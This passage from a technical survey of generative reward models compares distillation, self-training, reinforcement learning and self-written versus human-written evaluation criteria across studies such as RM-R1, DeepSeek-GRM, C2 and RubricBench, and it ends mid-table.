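- In distillation, a stronger model writes a full evaluation that ends in the labelled verdict, and the reward model learns to reproduce it. For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues showed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a pair with its label and asked them to justify the preference.
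- In self-training, the model writes several evaluations of its own, and the developers keep those with the right verdict. This approach comes from the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method for training models on their own successful solutions to reasoning problems.

When the training text includes an evaluation $c$ followed by a verdict $v$, the loss has two parts:

$$L = -\log \pi(c \mid x, y_A, y_B) - \log \pi(v \mid x, y_A, y_B, c)$$

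The first part of the fine-tuning loss sums over every token of the evaluation, while the second covers the verdict, which is usually a single token. With a 300-token evaluation, the verdict is one token out of 301. Fine-tuning therefore mostly trains the model on how an evaluation reads, and very little on whether it reaches the right conclusion.

Developers also have to decide whether to show the label to the stronger model. Kan and colleagues showed it to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that data quality wouldn't depend on how well Gemini could judge images by itself. They then discarded evaluations with missing parts, weights that didn't add up to 100%, or a weighted total that contradicted the label. For STEP-GRM, the reward model in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, a large Qwen model evaluated each pair, and the developers kept only the evaluations that matched the label.

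If the stronger model judges 75% of the pairs correctly without seeing the label, filtering removes the other quarter, which probably includes many of the hardest pairs. Showing the model the label keeps those pairs, but the evaluation may then be an argument for a conclusion that the model wouldn't have reached without help.

*Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on judging stories, applies the strictest filter. Several language models judge each pair of stories in both orders, and an evaluation enters the fine-tuning data only if they all choose the same story in both orders. This directly selects for stable verdicts. It also leaves clear-cut pairs for fine-tuning, so the developers use the remaining pairs, which have human labels, for reinforcement learning.

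### Two early warnings about imitation

In 2024, two teams found that fine-tuning a model on its own correct evaluations wasn't enough. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) used Llama-3.1-8B and 61,000 preference pairs from the public UltraFeedback dataset. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, with a majority vote over 32 samples for the generative models.

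| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, verdict only | 52.3 |
| None, reasoning before the verdict | 67.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct evaluations | 67.4 |
| DPO on its own correct and incorrect evaluations | 73.9 |
| Label-only fine-tuning, or a Bradley-Terry model | about 73–74 |

The model already tends to write text like its own correct evaluations, so training it to imitate them changes little. DPO also uses the incorrect evaluations, which gives the model information about how right and wrong judgements differ. Even so, training with written reasoning only matched label-only training on this kind of data.

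Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, reached the same conclusion with Con-J, a judge they built on Qwen2-7B. They sampled eight judgements for each pair of answers and matched right judgements with wrong ones, making up to four contrasting pairs. The eight judgements could all favour the same answer, which left nothing to contrast. They therefore also prompted the model with a hint about which answer was better, once with a correct hint and once with an incorrect one, to get a judgement for each side.

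With DPO on these contrasts, Con-J reached 72.4% accuracy on creative writing, 85.0% on maths and 70.1% on code. A version that only imitated the correct judgements was less accurate on every dataset. Ye and colleagues use an example to explain why imitation is weaker. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is correct for some pairs, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is correct for others. A model that imitates both learns the wording they share, but the judgement depends only on the numbers.

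Ye and colleagues also added an imitation term to Con-J's training, with a weight of one millionth, to keep DPO from over-optimising. For a 200-token judgement with an average loss of 1 per token, the term would contribute 0.0002, while the DPO loss starts at about 0.69, so any stabilising effect must have been tiny.

Both studies used evaluations that the reward model had written itself. A stronger model's evaluations can contain knowledge and habits that the reward model lacks, so the warnings apply less directly to distillation.

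### RM-R1: the reward curve with and without distillation

The most direct evidence that fine-tuning prevents collapse comes from two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the run without distillation, the evaluations grew steadily longer as the model learned to reason, but the reward dropped sharply near the end. Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. In the other run, the distilled model wrote longer evaluations from the start. These became shorter, then longer again, while the reward rose smoothly throughout.

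This comparison covers two training runs that used different reward formulas, so it can't show how often a run without distillation would collapse, or how much the change of formula contributed. A run that collapses late can still be useful, because developers can save the model at regular intervals and go back to an earlier version.

Accuracy tests of the 32-billion-parameter version show what the different kinds of fine-tuning data are worth:

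| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only SFT, about 9,000 examples | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Distillation, same examples | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Label-only SFT, all data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distillation, then label-only SFT on all data | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

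The published average in the first row is slightly too low, since its three scores average 76.8. Distillation on 9,000 examples still beats label-only training on the full dataset. Adding label-only training after distillation lowered the average from 79.2 to 77.8 and the RMB score from 72.0 to 65.4. This second stage taught the model to answer without writing an evaluation, and most of the first stage's benefit was lost.

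Most of the advantage of written evaluations comes from RMB. The full method beats label-only training on all the data by 7.1 points on RMB, 3.7 on RM-Bench and only 0.5 on RewardBench. Since RMB's labels and the distilled evaluations both come from language models, some of the gain may reflect preferences that these models share. The 3.7 points on RM-Bench are harder to explain this way, because many of its labels come from code tests and known solutions.

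### DeepSeek-GRM: fine-tuning on accepted attempts

Liu and colleagues use a form of self-training they call rejective fine-tuning. The untrained model evaluates each set of answers several times, and they reject every evaluation whose scores disagree with the label. They also drop a query if all its evaluations were right, since the model has little to learn from it. The same format covers one, two or more answers, so the model practises all three cases before reinforcement learning begins.

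For some queries, none of the attempts was right. Liu and colleagues added one hinted attempt per query, in which the prompt named the best answer, and kept it if the scores agreed with the hint. Hints make hard queries usable, but some of the hinted critiques took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. A model that already knows which proof is correct can state the result without checking the steps, and fine-tuning on such critiques teaches it to skip them.

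The ablations, which retrain the model without some of its training data, suggest that the unhinted attempts were more valuable than the hinted ones. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model averaged 68.8% over the four tests. It averaged 68.0% without the hinted attempts and 67.4% without the unhinted ones. Removing general instruction data, which consists of ordinary requests and good responses, lowered the average much more, to 63.3%. Learning to judge seems to depend heavily on a basic ability to follow instructions.

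Liu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on a model that had seen the general instruction data but no example evaluations. This makes it possible to separate the effects of the two stages:

| Fine-tuning data | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| General instructions and accepted evaluations | 68.8 | 69.9 |

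Supervised fine-tuning on example evaluations adds 2.7 points when measured before reinforcement learning, but only 1.2 when measured after it. Reinforcement learning adds 2.6 points to a model that wasn't fine-tuned on these examples and 1.1 to one that was. The gains overlap, so either stage can partly replace the other. The examples weren't necessary for successful reinforcement learning, at least for a model with 27 billion parameters, because training also succeeded without them.

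### Keeping the format

A reward for the right verdict penalizes format errors only in the part of the output that contains the verdict. If DeepSeek-GRM failed to write readable scores, it would lose the reward, but it could stop writing criteria and still receive the full reward. Many developers therefore add a format reward for following the required layout. STEP-GRM's format reward has one fifth the weight of its reward for the right verdict.

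Liu and colleagues left out the format reward and strengthened the KL penalty, which makes it costly to move away from the starting model. Suppose the fine-tuned model skips the criteria in one evaluation out of 1,000, and reinforcement learning raises this to one in two. Each evaluation without criteria then incurs a penalty of roughly

$$\beta \log\frac{0.5}{0.001} \approx 6.2\,\beta$$

With a large enough $\beta$, the penalty for skipping the criteria outweighs any gain from doing so. But the penalty can only preserve what the starting model already does, so it works well together with fine-tuning. If the starting model wrote criteria half the time, the same penalty would keep it near that rate. A strong penalty also slows down useful changes, such as a better choice of criteria. Liu and colleagues give a second reason for using a strong penalty, which is to prevent severe biases.

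Chen and colleagues added a format reward to RM-R1 after distillation and found no significant difference in accuracy. They conclude that the model had already learned the layout. The case for fine-tuning is more straightforward for format than for the other two kinds of stability, because a few thousand examples in the right layout teach that layout directly.

### Do the verdicts become more consistent?

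Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affect repeated verdicts differently. The table gives DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy without random sampling, with one random sample, and with the scores of eight samples added together.

| Stage | No random sampling | One sample | Eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 |

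Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy by only 0.1 points with a single random sample, but by 1.3 points when eight samples voted. Voting helps only with errors that vary from sample to sample, so the larger gain suggests that more of the model's errors were of this kind after reinforcement learning.

To measure how stable the criteria are, Kan and colleagues had RubricRM write five sets of criteria for the same instruction and compared their meanings. The average similarity was 0.76 for image generation and 0.80 for image editing, compared with 0.60 and 0.65 between criteria for different instructions of the same type. This consistency probably comes from fine-tuning, because the reinforcement learning stage supplied ready-made criteria and trained only the scoring. Similar criteria can still lead to different scores, so this doesn't establish that the verdicts are stable.

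### Collapse after fine-tuning

RubricRM's training also shows that fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a stable run. The model had learned from more than 15,000 full evaluations for each task, but without a further safeguard its reward collapsed late in reinforcement learning. Its evaluations suddenly became much longer. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are, drifted upwards before it collapsed too.

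Kan and colleagues trace the problem to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. RubricRM's reward can take any value between 0 and 1, because it measures how closely the model's scores on each criterion match those of the stronger model. Suppose four evaluations of the same pair earn 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. The standard deviation is only 0.0043, so GRPO pushes the last evaluation up with a weight of 1.73 and the others down with weights of 0.58. Rewards of 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.90 would produce the same weights, so a meaningless difference of 0.01 changes the model as strongly as a real difference of 0.70.

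As the model improves, more groups have nearly identical high rewards, and more of the training signal is noise. To address this, the team ignored any group whose rewards had a standard deviation below 0.05. With this filter, the reward stayed within a narrow range, the evaluations kept a reasonable length, and the entropy changed smoothly.

A reward of +1 or −1 can't cause this failure. Either all the evaluations in a group earn the same reward, and GRPO gets no training signal from the group, or at least one differs by 2 points. If RM-R1's run without distillation collapsed for a different reason, fine-tuning may prevent some collapses while others require a change to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

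In RubricRM, Kan and colleagues also tested the fine-tuning data by training the same models on the same pairs, once with labels only and once with full criteria-based evaluations. The criteria-based versions scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.1 points. The exception was an image-editing test on which the 4-billion-parameter label-only model led by 2.1 points. On MMRB2, a test with 1,000 pairs of generated images, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% before training, 65.1% after training with labels only and 70.1% after training with full evaluations.

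However, only the criteria-based models learned from Gemini's text. Gemini 3.1 Pro itself scored 74.4% on MMRB2, so part of the criteria-based models' advantage may come from details Gemini detected in the images. Whether or not it is organised by criteria, a written evaluation can include details that a label can't, such as a six-fingered hand in one picture.

### Does reinforcement learning do most of the work?

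Chen and colleagues warn that distilled models often overfit to patterns in the training text, and present reinforcement learning as the remedy. The table shows that the sizes of the gains aren't enough to determine how much each stage contributes. Each row uses a different test or set of tests, so results are comparable only within a row.

| Reward model | Before | After fine-tuning on evaluations | After reinforcement learning |
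|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 66.1 | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| RM-R1, 32B | – | 79.2 | 81.2 |
| STEP-GRM, 4B, outcome-only version | – | 77.6 | 78.3 |
| RubricRM, 9B, MMRB2 image generation | 66.9 | 70.3 | 72.0 |

Reinforcement learning adds only 0.7 to 2.0 points in these rows, but it came second in every case. The first stage produces most of the gain because it teaches what either stage could have taught. When Chen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without distillation, the RewardBench average rose from 85.8% to 89.5%. Prompts that asked for criteria and sorted the queries by type raised it to 90.8%, and distillation added only another 0.6 points. The DeepSeek-GRM experiments showed the same pattern in both directions.

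Distillation specifically helped RM-R1 on RewardBench's ordinary chat section. Reinforcement learning without distillation had lowered accuracy there from 95.8% to 92.3%, and the full method brought it back up to 95.3%. On the reasoning section, however, the version without distillation scored slightly higher, at 96.3% compared with 95.2%.

Fine-tuning also helps choose the examples for reinforcement learning. In STEP-GRM, the fine-tuned model judges each remaining pair eight times, and only pairs that it gets right two to six times are kept. Since GRPO needs both right and wrong verdicts on a pair, a model that starts with a reasonable success rate has more pairs to learn from. *Think-RM* (2025) similarly trains a model to imitate long chains of reasoning, then refines them through reinforcement learning.

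The strongest evidence for reinforcement learning comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which tested a 4-billion-parameter judge of creative writing. The judge scored 60.0% without training, 60.7% after self-training with STaR, 64.7% after distillation from a larger Qwen model, and 83.2% after GRPO. The labels came from another reward model, which matches readers' votes 79% of the time. GRPO rewards the judge for matching that reward model's preferences, which the larger Qwen model's evaluations may not reflect. Label-only fine-tuning also did far better than no training, though not quite as well as GRPO. These differences may therefore depend less on whether the judge learns by imitation than on whether its training teaches the preferences that the test measures.

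Label-only fine-tuning shows signs of overfitting in the RM-R1 results. With more data, the model's RewardBench score rose by 2.1 points while its RMB score fell by 1.0. The model may have learned features of its training pairs that carry over to RewardBench but not to RMB.

Two systems trained without reinforcement learning show that imitating full evaluations can work well. In *CDRRM*, fine-tuning the judge as well as the criteria writer raised the 8-billion-parameter system's average over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB from 85.8% to 87.0%. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 83.5%. Training the judge on more than 3,000 examples brought no further improvement.

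The other system is by Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, who extended GRAM to write its reasons. They first trained a separate model to explain a given preference, using 40,500 examples with feedback written by people. It then wrote explanations for a million labelled pairs. To avoid the stock phrases that Ye and colleagues had warned about, the team sampled several explanations $z$ for each pair $s$ with label $l$ and ranked them by

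$$\text{score} = -\frac{\log \pi(z \mid s, l)}{\log \pi(z)}$$

An explanation gets a high score if it is likely given the pair but unlikely without it. For example, a detailed explanation with a log-probability of −50 given the pair and −200 without it would score −0.25. A stock phrase such as "this response is clearer and more helpful" might have log-probabilities of −10 and −12, for a lower score of −0.83.

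The reward model learned from these explanations and then from three rounds of half a million unlabelled pairs, for which it predicted the labels itself. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base, it scored 85.7% on RM-Bench. A generative model trained on the same labelled pairs without explanations scored 79.2%, and a scalar model scored 76.0%. The additional unlabelled data account for part of the lead. The result is still evidence against the view that fine-tuning can teach only surface patterns, although it required a filter designed to remove those patterns and far more data than RM-R1's 9,000 distilled examples.

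## Do self-written criteria make verdicts more accurate?

The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained DeepSeek-GRM and a Bradley-Terry model from the same base model. DeepSeek-GRM scored lower on both halves of PPE, but higher on RewardBench and 11 points higher on RMB. It averaged 69.9%, compared with 68.6% for the Bradley-Terry model.

### Safety decides the comparison

The scores for the separate parts of PPE and RMB show where that lead comes from:

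| Part of the test | Bradley-Terry | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference, human votes | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE Correctness, general knowledge | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| PPE Correctness, maths | 73.2 | 68.8 |
| PPE Correctness, graduate-level science | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| PPE Correctness, code | 68.8 | 50.1 |
| PPE Correctness, instruction following | 66.0 | 59.8 |
| RMB, helpfulness, pairs | 83.0 | 80.5 |
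| RMB, harmlessness, pairs | 51.0 | 76.1 |

The Bradley-Terry model is ahead in every row except harmlessness, where its accuracy is close to chance. On RMB's sets with several answers, it also leads on helpfulness, by 1.7 points, and trails on harmlessness, by 23.4.

The RewardBench results probably follow this pattern too, but the published figures contain a mistake. The Bradley-Terry model's four section scores average 87.1%, not the 81.7% given as its total. A pairwise scalar model from the same experiment has section scores that average 81.7% and a total of 87.1%, so two entries appear to be swapped. If the totals are swapped, the Bradley-Terry model leads overall by 70.0% to 69.9%. Whichever entries are wrong, it beats DeepSeek-GRM on chat, hard chat and reasoning, and loses only on safety.

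The criteria explain little of DeepSeek-GRM's advantage on RMB. A version that writes no criteria still scores 67.1%, more than nine points above the Bradley-Terry model. Differences in training are a more likely cause. The Bradley-Terry model was trained only on preference data, whereas DeepSeek-GRM was first trained on about a million general instructions and 186,000 evaluations by a much larger model. A strong KL penalty then kept it close to that starting point. When Liu and colleagues tried a weaker penalty, DeepSeek-GRM tended to collapse on the harmlessness part of RMB. The preference data may have pushed both models towards poor judgements of harmful requests, and the penalty may have protected only DeepSeek-GRM.

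Self-written criteria also don't guarantee higher accuracy than a Bradley-Terry model. The same team trained a pairwise judge on nearly the same data, with a prompt that also asks for weighted criteria, and it averaged 67.8%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model. DeepSeek-GRM did better than the Bradley-Terry model at rating answers one at a time. On ReaLMistake, which tests whether a model can detect errors in a single answer, it ranked a sound answer above a faulty one 72.2% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the Bradley-Terry model. However, only DeepSeek-GRM had been trained on single answers, because the Bradley-Terry loss needs pairs.

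### Adding and removing the criteria

A cleaner test keeps the reward model the same and removes only the criteria. Without them, DeepSeek-GRM's average score fell by 2.4 points, from 69.9% to 67.5%. It lost 4.0 points on RewardBench and between 1.6 and 1.9 on each of the other three benchmarks. The effect is consistent but not large. For comparison, leaving the maths data out of training lowered DeepSeek-GRM's RewardBench score by 3.0 points.

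The criteria added little to the gain from voting, although the ability to sample many sets of criteria is one of the main arguments for the design. Summing the scores from eight samples raised the average by 0.7 points with criteria and by 0.5 points without them.

Chen and colleagues instead added criteria to RM-R1. The 32-billion-parameter version trained without distillation scored 89.5% on RewardBench when it compared the answers in writing but without criteria. A prompt that also asked for weighted criteria raised the score by 0.6 points to 90.1%. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on safety, 1.0 on hard chat and 0.5 on ordinary chat, and fell by 0.2 on reasoning. The hard chat section has 456 pairs, so the gain there is about five pairs, and a second training run might easily have changed the result by as many.

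Having RM-R1 sort the queries into chat and reasoning before judging added another 0.7 points. Most of this came from the reasoning section, where accuracy rose from 94.2% to 96.3%. On reasoning queries, RM-R1 solves the problem instead of writing criteria, so it gained about as much from skipping the criteria on these queries as it had from writing them.

Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested whether criteria help a language model that has not been trained as a judge. They had GPT-4o write criteria and then score the answers, four times per item. They also made a filtered set with only the criteria that led to scores matching the label.

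| Judge and criteria | RewardBench, hard chat | PPE, instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o's own criteria didn't make it more accurate, but the filtered criteria added about one and a half points on each test. The filter used the labels of the same items used to measure accuracy, so the filtered results show what better criteria might achieve, not what a model could do on new queries. Gemma, the weaker judge, gained almost five points on hard chat from its own criteria but nothing on instruction following.

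The filtered criteria had led GPT-4o to the right verdict, but they didn't suit every judge. When Liu and colleagues gave them to the trained DeepSeek-GRM in place of its own, the model's accuracy fell by 1.3 points on both tests. This fits the reasoning behind Rubric-ARM, which trains its criteria writer to help one particular judge.

### When criteria lower accuracy

Yue and colleagues found that self-written criteria can make verdicts less accurate. When Qwen3-8B judged answers using criteria it had written from the query alone, instead of judging them directly, its accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.6% on RewardBench 2 and from 82.4% to 78.0% on RewardBench. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model, gained 0.4 percentage points from its own criteria on RewardBench 2 and lost 1.7 on RewardBench.

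Training a model to write the criteria didn't solve the problem. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 when it used criteria from Rubric-ARM's trained writer or from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models were given only the query when writing the criteria.

| Domain | No criteria | Criteria from Rubric-ARM | Criteria from DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 52.2 | 47.7 | 50.5 |
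| Focus | 74.4 | 77.7 | 77.4 |
| Maths | 59.0 | 51.8 | 62.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 30.0 | 39.4 | 41.1 |
| Safety | 69.6 | 41.1 | 53.4 |
| Average | 57.0 | 51.6 | 57.0 |

Criteria improve accuracy on precise instructions, where a checklist can restate what the user asked for, and reduce it most on safety. Across the other four domains, Rubric-ARM's criteria leave average accuracy almost unchanged, at 54.2% compared with 53.9% without criteria, while those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raise it to 57.9%.

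A plausible reason is that criteria written from a harmful request alone describe what an answer needs to fulfil it. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, the criteria might call for clear steps and a complete explanation. A refusal meets neither, so the judge picks the answer that helps with the break-in.

To find other causes of failure, Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify 200 failed judgements from each domain. It attributed 34.2% of them to missing criteria and 24.1% to criteria that were misaligned or too rigid. Telling the judge that the criteria were only an AI-generated reference didn't stop bad criteria from misleading it.

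In the *C2* paper, Kawabata and Sugawara measured how far a set of criteria moves a judge. They first trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and the weaker Tulu3-8B, to reason about a pair of answers before naming the better one. Let $c$ stand for the query with both answers, $l$ for the label, and $r$ for a set of criteria. The effect of the criteria is the change in the probability that the judge gives to the labelled answer:

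$$\Delta = p(l \mid c, r) - p(l \mid c)$$

For most sets of criteria that the untrained models wrote, $\Delta$ was close to zero. This could mean that the judges ignored the criteria, or that the criteria were too poor to help. To find out which, Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 grade five sets of criteria for each pair on a scale of 1 to 5. They then picked 300 hard RM-Bench pairs with at least one good set (graded 4 or 5) and one bad set (graded 1 or 2).

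| Criteria | Qwen3-8B | Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 50.3 |
| Random | 62.4 | 48.3 |
| Good | 74.7 | 58.5 |
| Bad | 49.3 | 39.6 |

Compared with using no criteria, good criteria raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 13.6 points and bad ones lowered it by almost 12, so the judges clearly use the criteria. The size of the gain is less certain, because GPT-5 graded the criteria with access to the preference labels, partly on how well they separated the two answers. Like DeepSeek's filter, this method uses the labels to select criteria.

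### How far human criteria go

People can write useful criteria without knowing the label. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators who saw only the query wrote criteria for 1,147 response pairs from existing tests, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. Two people worked independently on each query, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria they agreed on. Most queries ended up with four to six yes-or-no questions, each covering a single requirement.

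The team then gave language-model judges either no criteria, their own criteria or the human ones:

| Judge | No criteria | Its own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Most of the judges are 55 to 60% accurate with their own criteria and about 85% accurate with human-written ones. The gap is at least 22 points for every judge, including the stronger models.

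The low scores in the first column need careful interpretation because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs to keep the test difficult. They selected pairs that had a complex query, a misleading surface, or evaluations by judge models that turned up at least two reasoning errors. A surface counted as misleading if the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident. Any judge that favours long or polished answers will do badly on such pairs, which is how DeepSeek-V3.2 can score well below the 50% expected by chance. Scalar reward models scored between 47% and 50%.

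The selection probably also exaggerates how much good criteria help. On an ordinary pair, where the better answer also looks better, a judge is usually right without criteria. If one pair in ten were as hard as those in RubricBench, and criteria made no difference on the other nine, a gain of 27 points would shrink to less than three overall.

The comparison between no criteria and self-written criteria is also hard to interpret. Without criteria, the judges named a winner without writing any reasoning first, so DeepSeek-V3.2's gain of 19 points may come partly from thinking in text before deciding. The two Gemini models gained only 1.6 and 3.1 points, and the margin of error on 1,147 pairs is almost three points.

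Using more computation to write criteria didn't make verdicts more accurate. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled sets of criteria and 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57%. Asking the models to revise their criteria changed the results by about a point at most. Adding more human criteria did improve accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per query, already far above its score with 32 generated sets, and 85.3% with eight.

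Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods for writing criteria recovered 26% to 54% of the human questions, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human question. The team calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations. Some may actually be reasonable requirements that the annotators considered unimportant, but the judge still has to consider them.

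A list of criteria can look sensible and still reverse a verdict. In one example, a user asked for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database with a different query language, and wanted it to "handle all the cases". Nobody can do this in a single answer, so the human-written criteria required an admission that full coverage is unrealistic, a clear statement of which queries the code supports, and working code for those. The model's criteria treated "all the cases" as a requirement and added specific software libraries and design patterns that the user hadn't mentioned. Using these criteria, the model chose an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything but converted only part of SQL. It rejected an answer that explained the problem and covered a limited set of queries.

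In a similar case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The answer that asked for the rate did better under the human criteria. The model's criteria were about the arithmetic, so an answer that had made up a rate of 3% won. Fu and colleagues found the same problem with a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A single set of criteria required the complete list, which rewards answers that falsely claim to provide one.

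Even with human criteria, the best judges were wrong on about 15% of the pairs. Some of the labels are debatable, but the judges also misapplied the criteria. For example, a programmer asked for a complete replacement for a piece of code. One judge noted that the second answer didn't give the complete code that the criteria required, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

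### A judge that can reject criteria

Kawabata and Sugawara conclude from their experiments that a judge should be able to ignore bad advice. Their system, C2, trains a writer and a judge using only preference pairs. It needs examples of helpful and misleading criteria, which it creates by checking how each set affects an untrained judge. Without criteria, the judge favours the labelled answer $l$ over the other answer $\bar{l}$ by the margin

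$$m_{\emptyset} = \log p(l \mid c) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid c)$$

which is positive if the judge is right. The same calculation with a set of criteria $r$ in the prompt gives $m(r)$. The criteria count as helpful or misleading under these conditions:

$$\text{helpful: } m(r) > \max(0, m_{\emptyset}) \qquad \text{misleading: } m(r) < \min(0, m_{\emptyset})$$

Suppose the judge gives the labelled answer a probability of 60% without criteria, which is a margin of 0.41. A set of criteria that raises the probability to 80% gives a margin of 1.39 and is helpful. A set that lowers it to 30% gives a margin of −0.85 and is misleading. A set that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the verdict is still right but the margin is smaller.

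The untrained model writes 16 sets of criteria for each pair, and C2 keeps the most helpful set and the most misleading set. C2 found both kinds for 4,648 of 5,000 pairs with Qwen3-8B and for 4,903 with Tulu3-8B. The same untrained judge could therefore reach either verdict on more than 90% of pairs, depending on which set of its own criteria it read.

C2 trains the writer on these contrasts with DPO. It trains the judge with GRPO, using rewards for the right verdict, for correctly labeling the criteria as helpful or misleading, and for the right format. On a new pair, the judge follows the criteria if it labels them helpful. Otherwise it judges the pair again without them.

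The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The judge in the second row was trained on the same preference pairs as C2, but without criteria.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 89.1 | 80.1 | 69.7 | 60.9 | 75.0 |
| Trained without criteria | 89.8 | 81.3 | 67.6 | 60.1 | 74.7 |
| The same, with self-written criteria | 90.8 | 81.3 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
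| The same, with criteria from Qwen3-32B | 91.3 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 78.4 |
| C2 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 78.5 |

C2 beats the judge without criteria by 3.8 points on average, and its choices also produced better policies in a small training experiment. The largest gain, 6.5 points, is on RM-Bench. With Tulu3-8B, C2 averages 3.3 points higher than the judge without criteria, while ordinary self-written criteria lowered that judge's average by 2.2.

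In ablations on the three tests other than JudgeBench, Qwen3-8B averages 79.6% without criteria and 80.5% with criteria from the untrained writer. Training only the writer raises the average to 81.2%, training only the judge raises it to 82.0%, and training both raises it to 83.5%. Teaching the judge when to distrust criteria thus helps slightly more than teaching the writer to produce better ones. Leaving the misleading examples out of training lowers the full system's average to 80.7%.

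C2 writes about two and a half times as much text per verdict as the judge without criteria. To test whether the extra text alone explained the gain, Kawabata and Sugawara based the simpler judge's verdicts on a vote among two and a half times as many samples. C2 stayed about two points ahead on RewardBench. However, C2 also had more training, with roughly 14,300 examples made from the same preference pairs, compared with 5,000 for the simpler judge.

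C2's resistance to bad criteria is clearest when most of the criteria are bad. The team reused the 300 pairs from the earlier experiment and varied the share of good criteria sets from nine in ten to one in ten. The simpler Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy dropped from 73% to 52%, while C2's dropped only from 76% to 70%. The Tulu3-8B version of C2 was less successful. When nine in ten sets were good, it scored slightly below the simpler judge, apparently because it rejected some useful criteria.

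### One set of guidance for a whole domain

Yue and colleagues propose writing the guidance once per domain instead of once per query. Their method, Eval-Skill, produces a short document containing a workflow for judging and principles for particular situations. Unlike a plain list of criteria, the document can include instructions to check the facts first or to apply a rule only to certain types of query.

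Eval-Skill builds the document from 100 labelled cases in these steps:

1. The judge evaluates the cases. A second language model looks at its judgements alongside the labels and drafts several workflows.
2. Using these drafts as references, the second model writes five new workflows with different priorities. The two that give the best accuracy on the 100 cases survive, together with a merged version of both.
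3. The judge evaluates the cases again with each surviving workflow, and the second model adds principles that address the remaining mistakes.
4. The version with the highest accuracy on the 100 cases becomes the guidance for the domain. If the principles don't help, this can be a workflow on its own.

With this guidance, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the remaining cases of RewardBench 2 rose from 57.0% to 70.5%. A document produced by a simpler method, without the search over workflows, raised it to 62.9%. Accuracy rose in all five domains, including safety, where it went from 69.6% to 93.3%. The fixed document also did better than criteria that Qwen3-8B wrote for each query, which had lowered the average by more than six points. It adds no writing step during judging.

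The comparison isn't quite even, because only the domain guidance draws on labels from the same test, and it may reflect the preferences behind them. Results from transferring guidance between domains support this reading. When Qwen3-8B judged factuality with guidance written for the Focus domain, its accuracy fell by about a fifth, to roughly 41%. On JudgeBench, where Yue and colleagues wrote one document for four mixed subjects, Qwen3-8B didn't improve. In a medical test, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved noticeably.

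Eval-Skill also shows that a model can write useful guidance for itself if it has labelled examples to learn from. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored much higher on RewardBench 2 when it used documents it had written itself.

### Do training and sight of the answers explain the difference?

The studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because the models that wrote the criteria worked under different conditions. The table lists the comparisons of the same judge with and without criteria written by a model of its own size.

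| Judge | Test | Writer sees the answers | Judge trained with criteria | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
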